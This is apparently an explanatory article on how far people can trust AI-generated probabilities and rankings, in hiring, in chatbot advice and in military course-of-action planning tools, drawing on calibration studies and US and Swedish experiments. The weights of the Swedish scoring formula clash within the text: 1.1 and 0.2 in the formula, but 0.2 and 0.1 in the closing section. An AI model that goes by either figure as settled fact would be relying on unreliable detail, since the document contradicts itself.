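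In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, which ranks applicants for employers, in a California state court. Their complaint alleges that Eightfold gathers information about applicants beyond what they submit and scores their likely success in a job from 0 to 5. They argue that this makes its reports consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law that governs credit agencies. If so, applicants should be able to see their reports and dispute errors before an employer acts on them. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that applicants or its customers provide. The plaintiffs have yet to prove their claims.

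A win for Mobley would make a vendor liable for discriminatory results, but an applicant could win such a case without learning how the software had scored him. A win in the Eightfold suit would let applicants see and correct their reports, even if the rankings were not discriminatory.

Employers often point out that a person makes the final choice. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how independent that choice is. In the study, 528 people selected candidates for 16 kinds of job with help from a simulated AI. The researchers varied whether the AI favoured candidates of a particular race. They controlled the quality of the résumés and indicated race through names and membership of affinity groups.

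Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured it in up to 90% of cases. Some followed biased recommendations even though they considered the advice poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand made participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes.

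Recruiters who have to work with the person they hire might look more closely than these participants, who were not choosing their own colleagues. Still, the participants behaved much like the clinicians in the crisis-hotline experiment, who also showed no clear bias until they received a biased model's recommendations on what to do. Article 14's requirement that overseers be able to override the AI would have made little difference, because the participants were already free to reject its recommendations. An employer that wants to rely on human review as a defence would need to compare its recruiters' choices with and without the ranking.

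## Probabilities stated by chatbots

A chatbot will give a percentage for almost anything, including the likely causes of a rash, the best of three job offers or the chance of winning a dispute with a landlord. When there are several options, it can rank them within seconds and put a probability beside each. Nobody has tested that particular list on past cases, and often nobody has defined what would count as success. With the PSA or a credit score, a county or a regulator can at least compare the number with the outcome it is meant to predict, such as missed court dates or missed payments.

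### Three ways to get a probability

A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one of them, usually with some randomness. Suppose a user asks which of four drugs, labelled A to D, is the standard treatment for an illness, and the chatbot answers "B". Three numbers could describe how certain this answer is (the figures are invented):

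- The network gave the token "B" a probability of 80% just before the software picked it.
- Someone repeats the question 20 times, and 14 of the answers, or 70%, are B. With longer answers, software first has to group the ones that mean the same thing.
- The user asks the chatbot how sure it is, and it writes "95%".

Users normally see only the written number. Companies often withhold the token probabilities of their leading models, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*, and few people ask the same question 20 times.

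Nothing in the network forces the three numbers to agree. The model produces the "95%" as it does any other text, because such a number is likely to follow such an answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do.

This is clearest in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence in more than 90% of their answers, whether or not the answers were right. It also cites Miao and Ungar's finding that the internal signal that tracks a network's accuracy is separate from the signal behind the number it writes. The network may therefore contain information about its own errors that never reaches the user. The 2026 paper also describes training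 one small model to state, as its confidence, the share of its repeated answers that agreed. The preregistered attempt failed, and only a version devised afterwards gave a better result.

The probability a chatbot writes can still be the best one available. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that written probabilities could be a better guide than token probabilities for models tuned to follow instructions. The 2026 analysis treats the written probability as one noisy reading among several.

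Agreement between repeated answers can also mislead, because a model can repeat the same mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of wrong answers, only one of which varied widely. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different wrong dates, so repeating the question would have exposed the guess. They also asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The answer is 1, but all ten attempts gave 2 or 3, so at least five of them agreed on the same wrong number.

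### How further training can damage calibration

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. In post-training, developers use example answers, people's preferences and automatic grading to turn it into a useful assistant.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. According to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), when GPT-4 gave its chosen answer to a medical exam question a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability.

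Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities. If a model systematically gave its favoured answers too much probability, it could predict the training text better by scaling those probabilities down, so training pushes them down. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that when pretrained models answered a question repeatedly without reasoning first, the share of answers with the same meaning was a calibrated measure of accuracy, even in small models. In a comparison of three versions of one model, training on example answers did little harm to calibration, but further training on comparisons of better and worse answers left the model significantly miscalibrated.

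Calibration does not prevent false answers. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model will probably get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A calibrated model could still give those answers a low probability.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep giving confident wrong answers after post-training because developers compete on tests that reward guessing. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 exam questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. It scores 60 if it writes "I don't know" for the other 40, but 70 on average if it guesses. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

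Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions, to give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect to score:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the expected total for the model that guesses 40 times is 60 + 10 − 270 = −200. This rule is the same as the decision threshold when a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a missed point.

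Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, and their explanation for what happens after pretraining is an argument about incentives rather than an experiment. The argument is about whether a model answers at all, but it matters for written percentages too, because a grader that looks only at the answer won't penalize a model for writing "99%" beside every guess.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

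Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the grading so that the percentage matters. Their model wrote an answer and a confidence q, and training rewarded it according to this formula:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second is the Brier penalty for a single answer. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. These are the rewards for three possible levels of confidence:

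| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The model does best by stating the true 70%. Without the second term, its average reward would be 0.70 in every row.

Damani and colleagues also prove that the formula never favours a worse answer. A model that states the true probability p scores p² on average, so an answer with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 and one with a 30% chance scores 0.09. If the penalty for bad calibration were the only reward, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty, another common choice, could also favour deliberately wrong answers if used in this formula, because an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score −0.19 on average and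 a deliberately wrong one with 0% confidence would score 0.

The researchers tested the method on a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small compared with commercial chatbots. They trained it on questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, and removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on six other sets of questions. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's stated confidence and its share of correct answers.

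| Version of the model | Trained task: right answers | Trained task: calibration error | Other tasks: right answers | Other tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The second row supports the argument of Kalai and colleagues. In both sets of tasks, the calibration error equals the share of wrong answers, as it would if the model stated a probability close to 100% every time. The model's calibration error on the trained task fell from 0.53 to 0.37 only because it got more answers right.

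The third row shows that a written number doesn't have to imitate how people talk, as long as training ties it to accuracy. Telling the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty first was a poor substitute for this training, reducing the calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Later work has built on the same formula. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also subtracts the Brier penalty from a reward for correct answers.

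Outside the trained task, however, the stated confidence was still wrong by an average of 21 percentage points. The researchers also collected several answers to the same question, of which only one could be right, and added up the confidence the model had stated for each. On unfamiliar tasks, the totals tended to exceed 100%. A user might therefore get 70% for one explanation in one conversation and 60% for an incompatible one in another. A ranked list in a single reply would probably hide this inconsistency, because a chatbot can easily make the numbers in a list add up to 100%.

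### Frontier models in 2026

ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured the written confidence of 15 commercial models, the newest of them from early 2026. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. The questions fell into four groups:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
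- calculations in which one rounding error gives a plausible wrong answer
- the exact word at a given place in a well-known book
- facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day

Each question had four options, so a person who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. A model can do worse than random guessing on this measure even if it gets most questions right. For example, a model that answers 70% of questions correctly but always states 100% confidence scores 0.30.

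Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Nearly all of its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was badly overconfident about the puzzles and the words from books. It was also one of the newest models in the test, so users can't assume that newer models state their confidence more accurately. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of probabilities, and its answers were more often right when it stated a higher one. On average, it was underconfident in all four groups.

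A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models. The volunteer got 70.5% of the questions right. Stating a probability of 70.5% for every answer would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer halved the score by judging which answers were doubtful. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% right, and stating that figure every time would have scored 0.143. It therefore gained less than the volunteer from telling good answers from bad ones, but made up for it by getting more questions right. The Brier score alone does not show this difference. One volunteer is too few to represent people in general. Still, a doctor or manager who wants to know which answers to check cares most about the ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

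The unknowable questions show that a stated probability can be a poor guide to accuracy. Models tended to write 25%, the chance that a blind guess is right, even though the better models were right much more often than that. They seem to have used 25% to mean "I don't know". Such caution does little harm in a quiz, but if a model wrote 25% for a diagnosis that deserved 40%, a doctor who acts only above 30% would wrongly ignore it.

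ConfidenceBench includes no medical questions and no forecasts, and its ranking of models may not hold for either. A useful medical tool sometimes has to withhold an answer, but two 2026 studies cited in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that models may still fail to do so when the evidence is insufficient. Forecasts are hard because the answer does not yet exist, so no model can have read it. But anyone can check them once the outcome is known, as with rain forecasts.

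### Advice on what to do

All these measurements require known correct answers, which rarely exist for advice about actions. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether to take her landlord to a tribunal over a deposit. If she repeats the question 20 times and 18 replies recommend it, the 90% agreement measures how consistently the chatbot gives that advice. If a claim costs £50 and the deposit is £900, going ahead could be worthwhile even if her chance of winning is only 40%. But if the chatbot writes "I'm 90% confident you should go ahead", she could easily think she has a 90% chance of winning.

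A stated chance of winning is also hard to check. Suppose a chatbot tells each of 1,000 tenants that they have a 60% chance. If 300 go to the tribunal and 180 win, the estimate looks perfectly calibrated. But the other 700 settled or gave up, perhaps because they knew their cases were weaker. If only 30% of them would have won, the true figure for all 1,000 tenants is 39%. A hospital or court that uses a risk score at least records what happened to the people who took the recommended course. A chatbot's developer usually doesn't know what the tenant did or how the case turned out. Damani and colleagues' method can't correct such advice, because its reward depends on knowing the right answer.

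Even when a user supplies the probability, a chatbot's recommendation can depend on how she words it. Zhang and colleagues wrote 240 scenarios in which someone was considering a risky step involving health, money, careers, or consumer or legal rights. They described the odds either as a gain ("60% chance of a favorable outcome") or as a loss ("40% chance of not achieving the favorable outcome"). Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

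The answer changed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. Most often, a model gave an uncertain answer when the wording described the gain and advised against the step when it described the loss. The next most common change was from yes to uncertain. The share of answers that changed ranged from 21.6% for one of the Qwen models to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. For GPT-5 it was 33.4%.

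Randomness explains little of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational wording, repeated answers to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to different wordings. Since the probability was the same in both versions, the wording must have affected how the models weighed the possible results. In terms of the threshold formula, mentioning failure raised the chance of success a model required before it recommended going ahead.

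The scenarios mostly did not specify how much the person valued success or feared failure, so "uncertain" was often a defensible answer, but it should have been equally defensible in both wordings. Advice that stays the same across wordings can still be bad, and the study did not measure whether any of the recommendations were right.

Stating both probabilities in the prompt ("60% chance of success and 40% chance of failure") is a simple way to reduce the problem. In the follow-up, this cut changes from 34.2% of cases to 6.7%, about the level of ordinary randomness. Instructing the model to work out the underlying probabilities and ignore the framing was less effective, with changes in 22.8% of cases. A company that builds an advice service on a language model could restate the user's odds both ways before the model answers. Users who write their own questions can do the same, although few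 will know to.

### How people read a chatbot's answer

People often judge a chatbot's certainty from its prose, because the chatbot gives a probability only when asked. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues showed participants answers from language models with ordinary explanations, asked how likely each answer was to be right, and compared these judgements with the models' own confidence.

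The calibration error was much larger for the people than for the models. On multiple-choice questions, the models were somewhat overconfident, and people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the models' confidence, people were better at judging whether the answers were correct. The system therefore already contains some of the information users need, but confident wording hides it. Changing the wording helps only if the model's confidence is reasonably well calibrated, which was not the case for some models in ConfidenceBench.

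Another approach is to show people several results so they can see how much the results differ. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, tested this on data analysis, which people increasingly give to AI agents (programs that carry out several steps by themselves). Competent analysts can reach different results from the same data if they make different reasonable choices, such as which patients to exclude or which statistical model to use. An agent that returns only one result has made these choices for the user.

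The 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. They considered whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight. They stated their beliefs before and after seeing results that the researchers described as AI-generated. For one question they saw a single result, the highest or lowest from nine defensible analyses. For the other they saw results from either three of the analyses or all nine.

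The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result. Someone who starts at 10, sees a result of 50 and ends at 30 has moved halfway, which is a weight of 0.5. This weight was about 0.28 lower when participants saw several analyses, and their final beliefs were closer to the middle of the nine results. They also spent about 138 seconds longer on the results and reported more mental effort. Showing nine analyses instead of three brought only small further gains.

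Participants who saw analyses disagree mostly moved to the middle without becoming much less sure, since the range of values they considered plausible hardly widened. A few used the variety in worse ways, with one picking the analysis that best matched their existing belief and several looking for the single correct one. Still, people seldom think of the alternatives on their own. When asked what they would try next, only six participants proposed a specific different model or variable.

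The sample was small and came mainly from one university. The researchers also dropped outliers from their measure of how far people moved, which they had not planned to do. Participants saw results without probabilities, so the experiment does not establish that a ranked list with percentages would have the same effect. It does suggest that a chatbot could show users some of the disagreement between its repeated answers, though this would add two minutes of reading. A tenant who sees four replies in favour of a claim and two against it has a reason to ask where the replies differ. But if all six repeat the same mistake, as the miscounted Ds show they can, the display will make her more confident in it.

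### What developers say about responsibility

Developers' contracts leave most of the checking to the user. In its consumer terms of December 2024, OpenAI warned that output may be inaccurate and told users not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice. It required them to evaluate output before relying on it, with human review where appropriate. It also prohibited using output about a person for decisions with a legal or material effect on that person, such as those about credit, employment or medical care. An employer who asked ChatGPT to rank applicants by their chance of success and hired accordingly would have broken that rule.

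Companies also publish rules for how their models should behave, which set a higher standard than the contracts do. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks possible outcomes, from best to worst, as confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. Damani and colleagues' formula gives the same order, with rewards of 1, 0.75, 0, −0.25 and −1 if "hedged" means 50%, "confident" means 100% and no answer earns zero. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic calls for calibrated uncertainty and asks Claude not to convey more or less confidence than it has.

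These documents describe aims and give no calibration figure that a user could hold the company to. The contract makes users responsible for evaluating the output, but they can evaluate only some of it. The tenant can look up the law that a chatbot cites, but she can't check its 60% from a single outcome. Asking the chatbot to justify the figure won't verify it, since the justification is generated text too. The developer can run thousands of test questions on each model before release and publish the calibration results by subject, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues did from outside the company with 200 questions and about 9,000 queries.

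## Military plans ranked by chance of success

Developers can test a chatbot on thousands of questions with known answers, but no comparable collection of battles exists for testing software that ranks military plans. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists forecasts of a plan's chance of success among the uses of AI that government and industry leaders have proposed. Most of the planning tools that developers have described in public show some other number or only a ranking.

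### How a staff compares plans

A course of action is one possible way to carry out a mission. It sets out which units go where, when they move and what they do on arrival. For example, a commander who has to take a town across a river might attack over the main bridge or cross upstream and approach from behind.

Maathuis and Ambtman's *Fuzzy AHP Model for Courses of Action Comparison in Military Operations* describes how a staff prepares this choice. The officers first develop several plans that are feasible, suit the objective and carry acceptable risks. They then wargame each plan to see how it might unfold against the enemy's capabilities. Finally, they compare the plans and recommend one to the commander, who is responsible for the mission.

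Military staffs most often compare plans by weighted score. Suppose plan A gets 3 points for surprise and 1 for security, while plan B gets 1 for surprise and 2 for security. If both criteria count equally, A wins by 4 points to 3. If security counts three times as much, B wins by 7 to 6. Maathuis and Ambtman warn that this method is subjective. Their own software combines several experts' judgements on six criteria, including surprise and proportionality, but the resulting score is still based on opinions. Staffs ranked plans by number long before AI, and did not treat the totals as probabilities.

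### What the tools show

In 2021, the news site C4ISRNET described a US Army prototype called the Artificial Intelligence Course of Action Recommender. The commander enters a plan, and the tool tries alternatives in a simulation of ground combat. It then graphs their performance against the original plan's, and the user can replay any of them like a video. The article does not specify the measure of performance, which could be a win rate, a count of losses or a score.

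The Swedish Defence Research Agency's method is much better documented. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes software that selects positions for a battalion's platoons to stop an enemy advance. With 16 different platoons and 14 locations, there are about 2 × 10¹⁸ possible placements. The software simulates 256 of them, chosen to cover the range of possibilities, and then repeatedly varies the better ones. With ten platoons, it finishes after about 4,500 placements, in less than eight minutes.

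It ranks the placements by this score, where lower is better:

score = 1.1 × enemy strength left − 0.2 × own strength left

A strength of 1 represents a full armoured battalion. The weights imply that letting one enemy platoon survive is as bad as losing five and a half equally strong platoons of one's own. Schubert and colleagues give the highest priority to preventing a breakthrough, but a weighted sum can still rank a plan that allows one above a plan that prevents it. In an invented example, the first plan destroys the enemy completely and leaves the defenders with a strength of 0.20, for a score of −0.040. The second lets through an enemy strength of 0.03, about half a platoon, but leaves the defenders with 0.40. Its lower score of −0.047 ranks first. A commander guarding the only road to a city might well prefer the first plan.

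These results aren't probabilities, because the simulation takes battle losses from fixed tables and a placement gets the same result in every run. Two earlier Swedish tools also looked for plans that would reach a desired end state. *Simulation-based decision support for evaluating operational plans* (Schubert, Moradi and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that tested thousands of plans against possible courses of events. *A Stochastic Discrete Event Simulator for Effects-Based Planning* (Asadi and Schubert, 2013) describes a simulator that did include chance, but it picked plans by how close they came to the end state, not by their probability of reaching it.

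In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) used a language model instead of a search. They gave GPT-4 a mission, a description of the terrain, a list of forces and excerpts from military doctrine, and within seconds it wrote a plan with an order for every unit. They also instructed it to explain why the plan was feasible and acceptable. The language model generated that explanation, which is no more guaranteed to be calibrated than a chatbot's percentage.

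COA-GPT scores a plan by simulating it in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. A plan earns 10 points for each unit that crosses a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and loses 10 for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. Losing one unit to destroy one enemy unit leaves the score unchanged. The software runs these simulations only after the commander has approved a plan, so in this design the score can't help the commander choose one.

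The US Air Force ran three experiments in 2025 called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), software gave airmen a ranked list of weapons systems for each target, often with reasons. The software based the ranking on the commander's intent and the current situation. In the third, software wrote whole plans, and the Air Force then assessed whether they were viable.

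| Tool | What the number or order represents | Success probability? |
|---|---|---|
| US Army recommender | Simulated performance compared with the commander's plan | Unclear |
| Swedish placement software | Weighted score of surviving strength | No |
| COA-GPT | Average game score, plus a written justification | No |
| DASH 2 | Rank by fit with the commander's intent | None reported |
| DASH 3 | Share of a tool's plans judged viable | No |

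A ranking that shows only the order of the plans can mislead. When the Swedish software had seven platoons to place, it sorted its results into 51 groups of similar placements, and only two groups contained a placement that stopped the enemy. Its display of the ten best groups therefore included eight in which every placement failed. The display used colour to show this, but a plain numbered list would not have shown it.

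### What 68 wins in 100 runs would mean

A simulator that includes chance can produce something closer to a success probability, the share of runs in which a plan wins. Suppose a plan wins 68 of 100 runs. The standard error, which measures how much this share would typically vary if someone repeated the 100 runs, is:

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 100) = 0.047, or about 5 points

A rival plan that wins 64 runs may be just as good, because the gap between the two is only 4 points and the standard error of that difference is almost 7. Running each plan 10,000 times would reduce the standard error of each figure to about half a point and probably show which plan does better in the simulator.

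Running a simulation more times does not correct errors in the simulator. In the StarCraft scenario, nearly all the enemy units defended fixed positions. Suppose a plan wins 68% of the time against an enemy that stays in place but only 40% against one that moves, and there is a 30% chance that the enemy will move. Simulating only the stationary enemy would give 68% even after a million runs, but the plan's true chance of success is 0.7 × 0.68 + 0.3 × 0.40, or about 60%.

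The simulator's designers also have to decide which failures occur together. Suppose a plan succeeds only if all five of its weapons work, and each has a 90% chance of working. If the weapons fail independently, the plan has a 59% chance of success (0.9⁵). If only cloud can stop them, and it would stop all five at once, the chance is 90%. Two simulators could therefore use the same accurate data about each weapon and produce different chances of success for the plan.

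Someone also has to define success. Probasco and colleagues recall the story of King Croesus, who attacked Persia after an oracle told him that he would destroy a great empire if he did. He ended up destroying his own empire.

### Why the top plan's number is too high

The top-ranked plan's estimated chance of success tends to be too high, even when the estimate for each plan is unbiased, because picking the highest estimate favors plans whose chances were overestimated. Suppose a staff runs 100 simulations of each of five plans, all with a true 60% chance of success, and the estimates err independently with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The highest of the five estimates will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, so the top plan will appear to have about a 66% chance of success.

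The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It gets worse as the list gets longer, and with 300 equally good plans, the top one would show about 74%. Software that searches thousands of plans also tends to find those whose scores are most inflated by the simulator's mistakes. The Swedish simulation, for example, ignores terrain and weather, so it may rank first a placement that would fail in mud.

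The correction is to move every estimate towards the average:

corrected estimate = average + w × (estimate − average)

w = variance of true chances / (variance of true chances + variance of errors)

w is close to 1 when the plans' true chances of success differ widely, which leaves the estimates almost unchanged, and close to 0 when most of the spread is noise. Suppose the estimates for five plans are 68%, 63%, 60%, 57% and 52%. Their average is 60% and their variance is 36.5. A sampling error of 5 points accounts for 25 of that, which leaves 11.5 for real differences, so w is 11.5/36.5, or 0.32. Multiplying each plan's distance from the average by w lowers the top plan from 68% to 62.5% and the second from 63% to 61%. The first is still ahead, but by less than 2 points instead of 5, so a commander who prefers the second for another reason gives up little by choosing it.

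The correction can also change the order when some plans have been run more often than others. Suppose plan A wins 70% of 25 runs and plan B wins 67% of 400. The standard errors are roughly 10 and 2.5 percentage points. If plans average a 60% chance of success and their true chances have a standard deviation of 5 points, the correction lowers A's estimate to 62% and B's only to about 66%, so a tool that ranks by the raw figures wrongly puts A first.

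Five plans are too few to estimate w well, so a developer would need results from many earlier planning problems. The formula also deals only with errors that differ from plan to plan. If the simulator overrates every plan by 10 points, the average is 10 points too high, and so are the corrected estimates.

### Why battles rarely test the forecast

A hospital can compare its sepsis scores with thousands of outcomes, but armies fight far fewer battles, and each differs from the last. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) cites a database of 752 battles from 1904 to 1991, a period in which armies went from cavalry to guided missiles. A commander could not reliably spot a miscalibrated tool from 20 battles, just as a doctor could not from 20 patients, and an army may never fight 20 comparable battles with the same version of the software.

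Plans also change once fighting starts. Schubert and colleagues designed their method to produce new recommendations as a battle develops, so the force may win or lose with a plan quite different from the one first scored. Nobody learns how the rejected plans would have turned out, just as nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved on release.

These problems are older than AI. Probasco and colleagues cite research finding that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. They distinguish predicting where a ballistic missile will land from predicting what people will do. Weather follows well-understood physical laws and forecasters have plentiful data, yet their forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. An enemy commander can also change his plans because he has guessed yours.

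Parts of a plan are easier to check than its overall chance of success. The Army's developers wanted their recommender to highlight points where a mission could fail, such as a convoy that must arrive on time or a unit about to run out of fuel. Exercises can test travel time and fuel estimates, and a developer could publish how often they were right. That record would be better evidence than a single success probability for the whole plan, although accurate fuel estimates wouldn't show that the tool can predict who wins.

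### Speed and viability in the Air Force experiments

Most of the public evidence on how these tools perform with military staff comes from the DASH experiments. The DASH 2 figures come from Major General Robert Claude, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The DASH 3 figures come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account.

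| Experiment | People alone | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under a minute, 97% of the best tool's plans viable |

The gain in speed is large, but its size is uncertain. Claude's figures for DASH 2 imply that the software produced a set of plans 120 times faster, while Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster.

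The quality of the plans is harder to judge. Claude said that not all the software's plans in DASH 2 were viable, and that the errors were subtle. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was that the software could match a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloudy weather. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says that accuracy was on par with human performance. The two accounts are compatible, since people make mistakes too. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and the department estimates that a single fix would have raised this above 90%.

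The conditions of the DASH 3 experiment make its result less decisive than it looks. Ohlund described them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. Most participants had trained for air operations, and one had only two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered parts of them. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all this material for its software. Writing plans was only one of 13 steps towards an order that a force could carry out, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

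The comparison between the 97% and the 48% is also uneven, because the 97% is the score of the best of seven teams' tools, while the 48% describes the human planners in general. Some of the best tool's lead may be luck, for the same reason that the top plan's win rate is too high. A fairer test would pick the best tool on one set of problems and measure it on another. Even a perfect score would mean only that every plan was workable, and a workable plan can still lose.

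In May 2026, the Air Force held a larger experiment, called MASH, to test AI tools for battle management. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that early trends again showed much faster decisions, though the analysis was unfinished. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports another DASH round in September.

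COA-GPT's results were also mixed. Its text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI methods even without human feedback. After feedback, the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score. But its plans lost more friendly units than the expert or the earlier methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, while the others could adjust their orders throughout. The feedback was the same two prepared instructions every time, so the experiment didn't test whether a commander would notice what was wrong with a plan.

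### What officers gained and what the numbers leave out

Officers who spoke about the DASH tools mostly liked them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told Henley that she was sceptical at first but came to see the software's plans as a good starting point, and called some of them "about 80% solutions". Another airman told DefenseScoop that the lists helped when many tasks arrived at once. The Air Force or reporters chose these few people to quote. The public accounts don't report how often participants accepted a bad plan because it was listed first, which was the danger in the skin-lesion experiments.

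Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said he would normally think of using a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, but the exercise made him consider satellites, which would not put a crew at risk. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. The tool is most useful to him when it suggests something he would never have considered, but he is also least able to check those suggestions.

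Supporters value the tools for this wider range of options as well as for speed. A tired staff with 16 minutes may write three plans that resemble what it did last time. Software can vary the plan thousands of times and apply all of the commander's guidance to each version. C4ISRNET reported that the Army's recommender had found improvements to commanders' own plans, although in a simulation.

Gallitelli, an Italian army major, objects that planners may come to value only what the software can count. His main example is the Vietnam War, when the US defence department under Secretary Robert McNamara measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Units inflated the figures to please their superiors, and the count did not measure the enemy's determination to keep fighting. In a later survey, only 2% of American commanders considered the count an effective measure of success. Gallitelli acknowledges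 that studies of past battles have found force ratios and rates of advance useful, but he adds that morale, leadership and surprise also affect who wins and are very hard to quantify.

The Swedish score counts surviving combat strength, and the StarCraft score counts bridges crossed and units destroyed. Neither includes soldiers' fatigue or danger to civilians. A traditional staff comparison can include them, because an officer can make a rough judgement such as giving a plan 2 points out of 5 for proportionality. A commander can still consider them after reading a ranked list, but he then has to justify departing from the ranking. If plan A is rated at 68% and plan B at 64%, choosing B because it puts civilians in far less danger looks like accepting a lower chance of success, even though the 4-point gap may be noise. The law of war may also forbid A, whatever its chance of success.

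### Who writes the list

In an ordinary headquarters, the commander can ask the officer who wrote a plan why it avoids a certain bridge and which alternatives the staff dropped. When software writes the options, the commander makes some of his most important decisions before any plan exists. He sets the objective, the priorities and the criteria for success, and the software looks for plans that best meet them. The developers make other choices for him. For example, Schubert and colleagues chose the weights of 0.2 and 0.1 that balance the two sides' losses, and the rule for deciding when two placements are similar enough to show only one.

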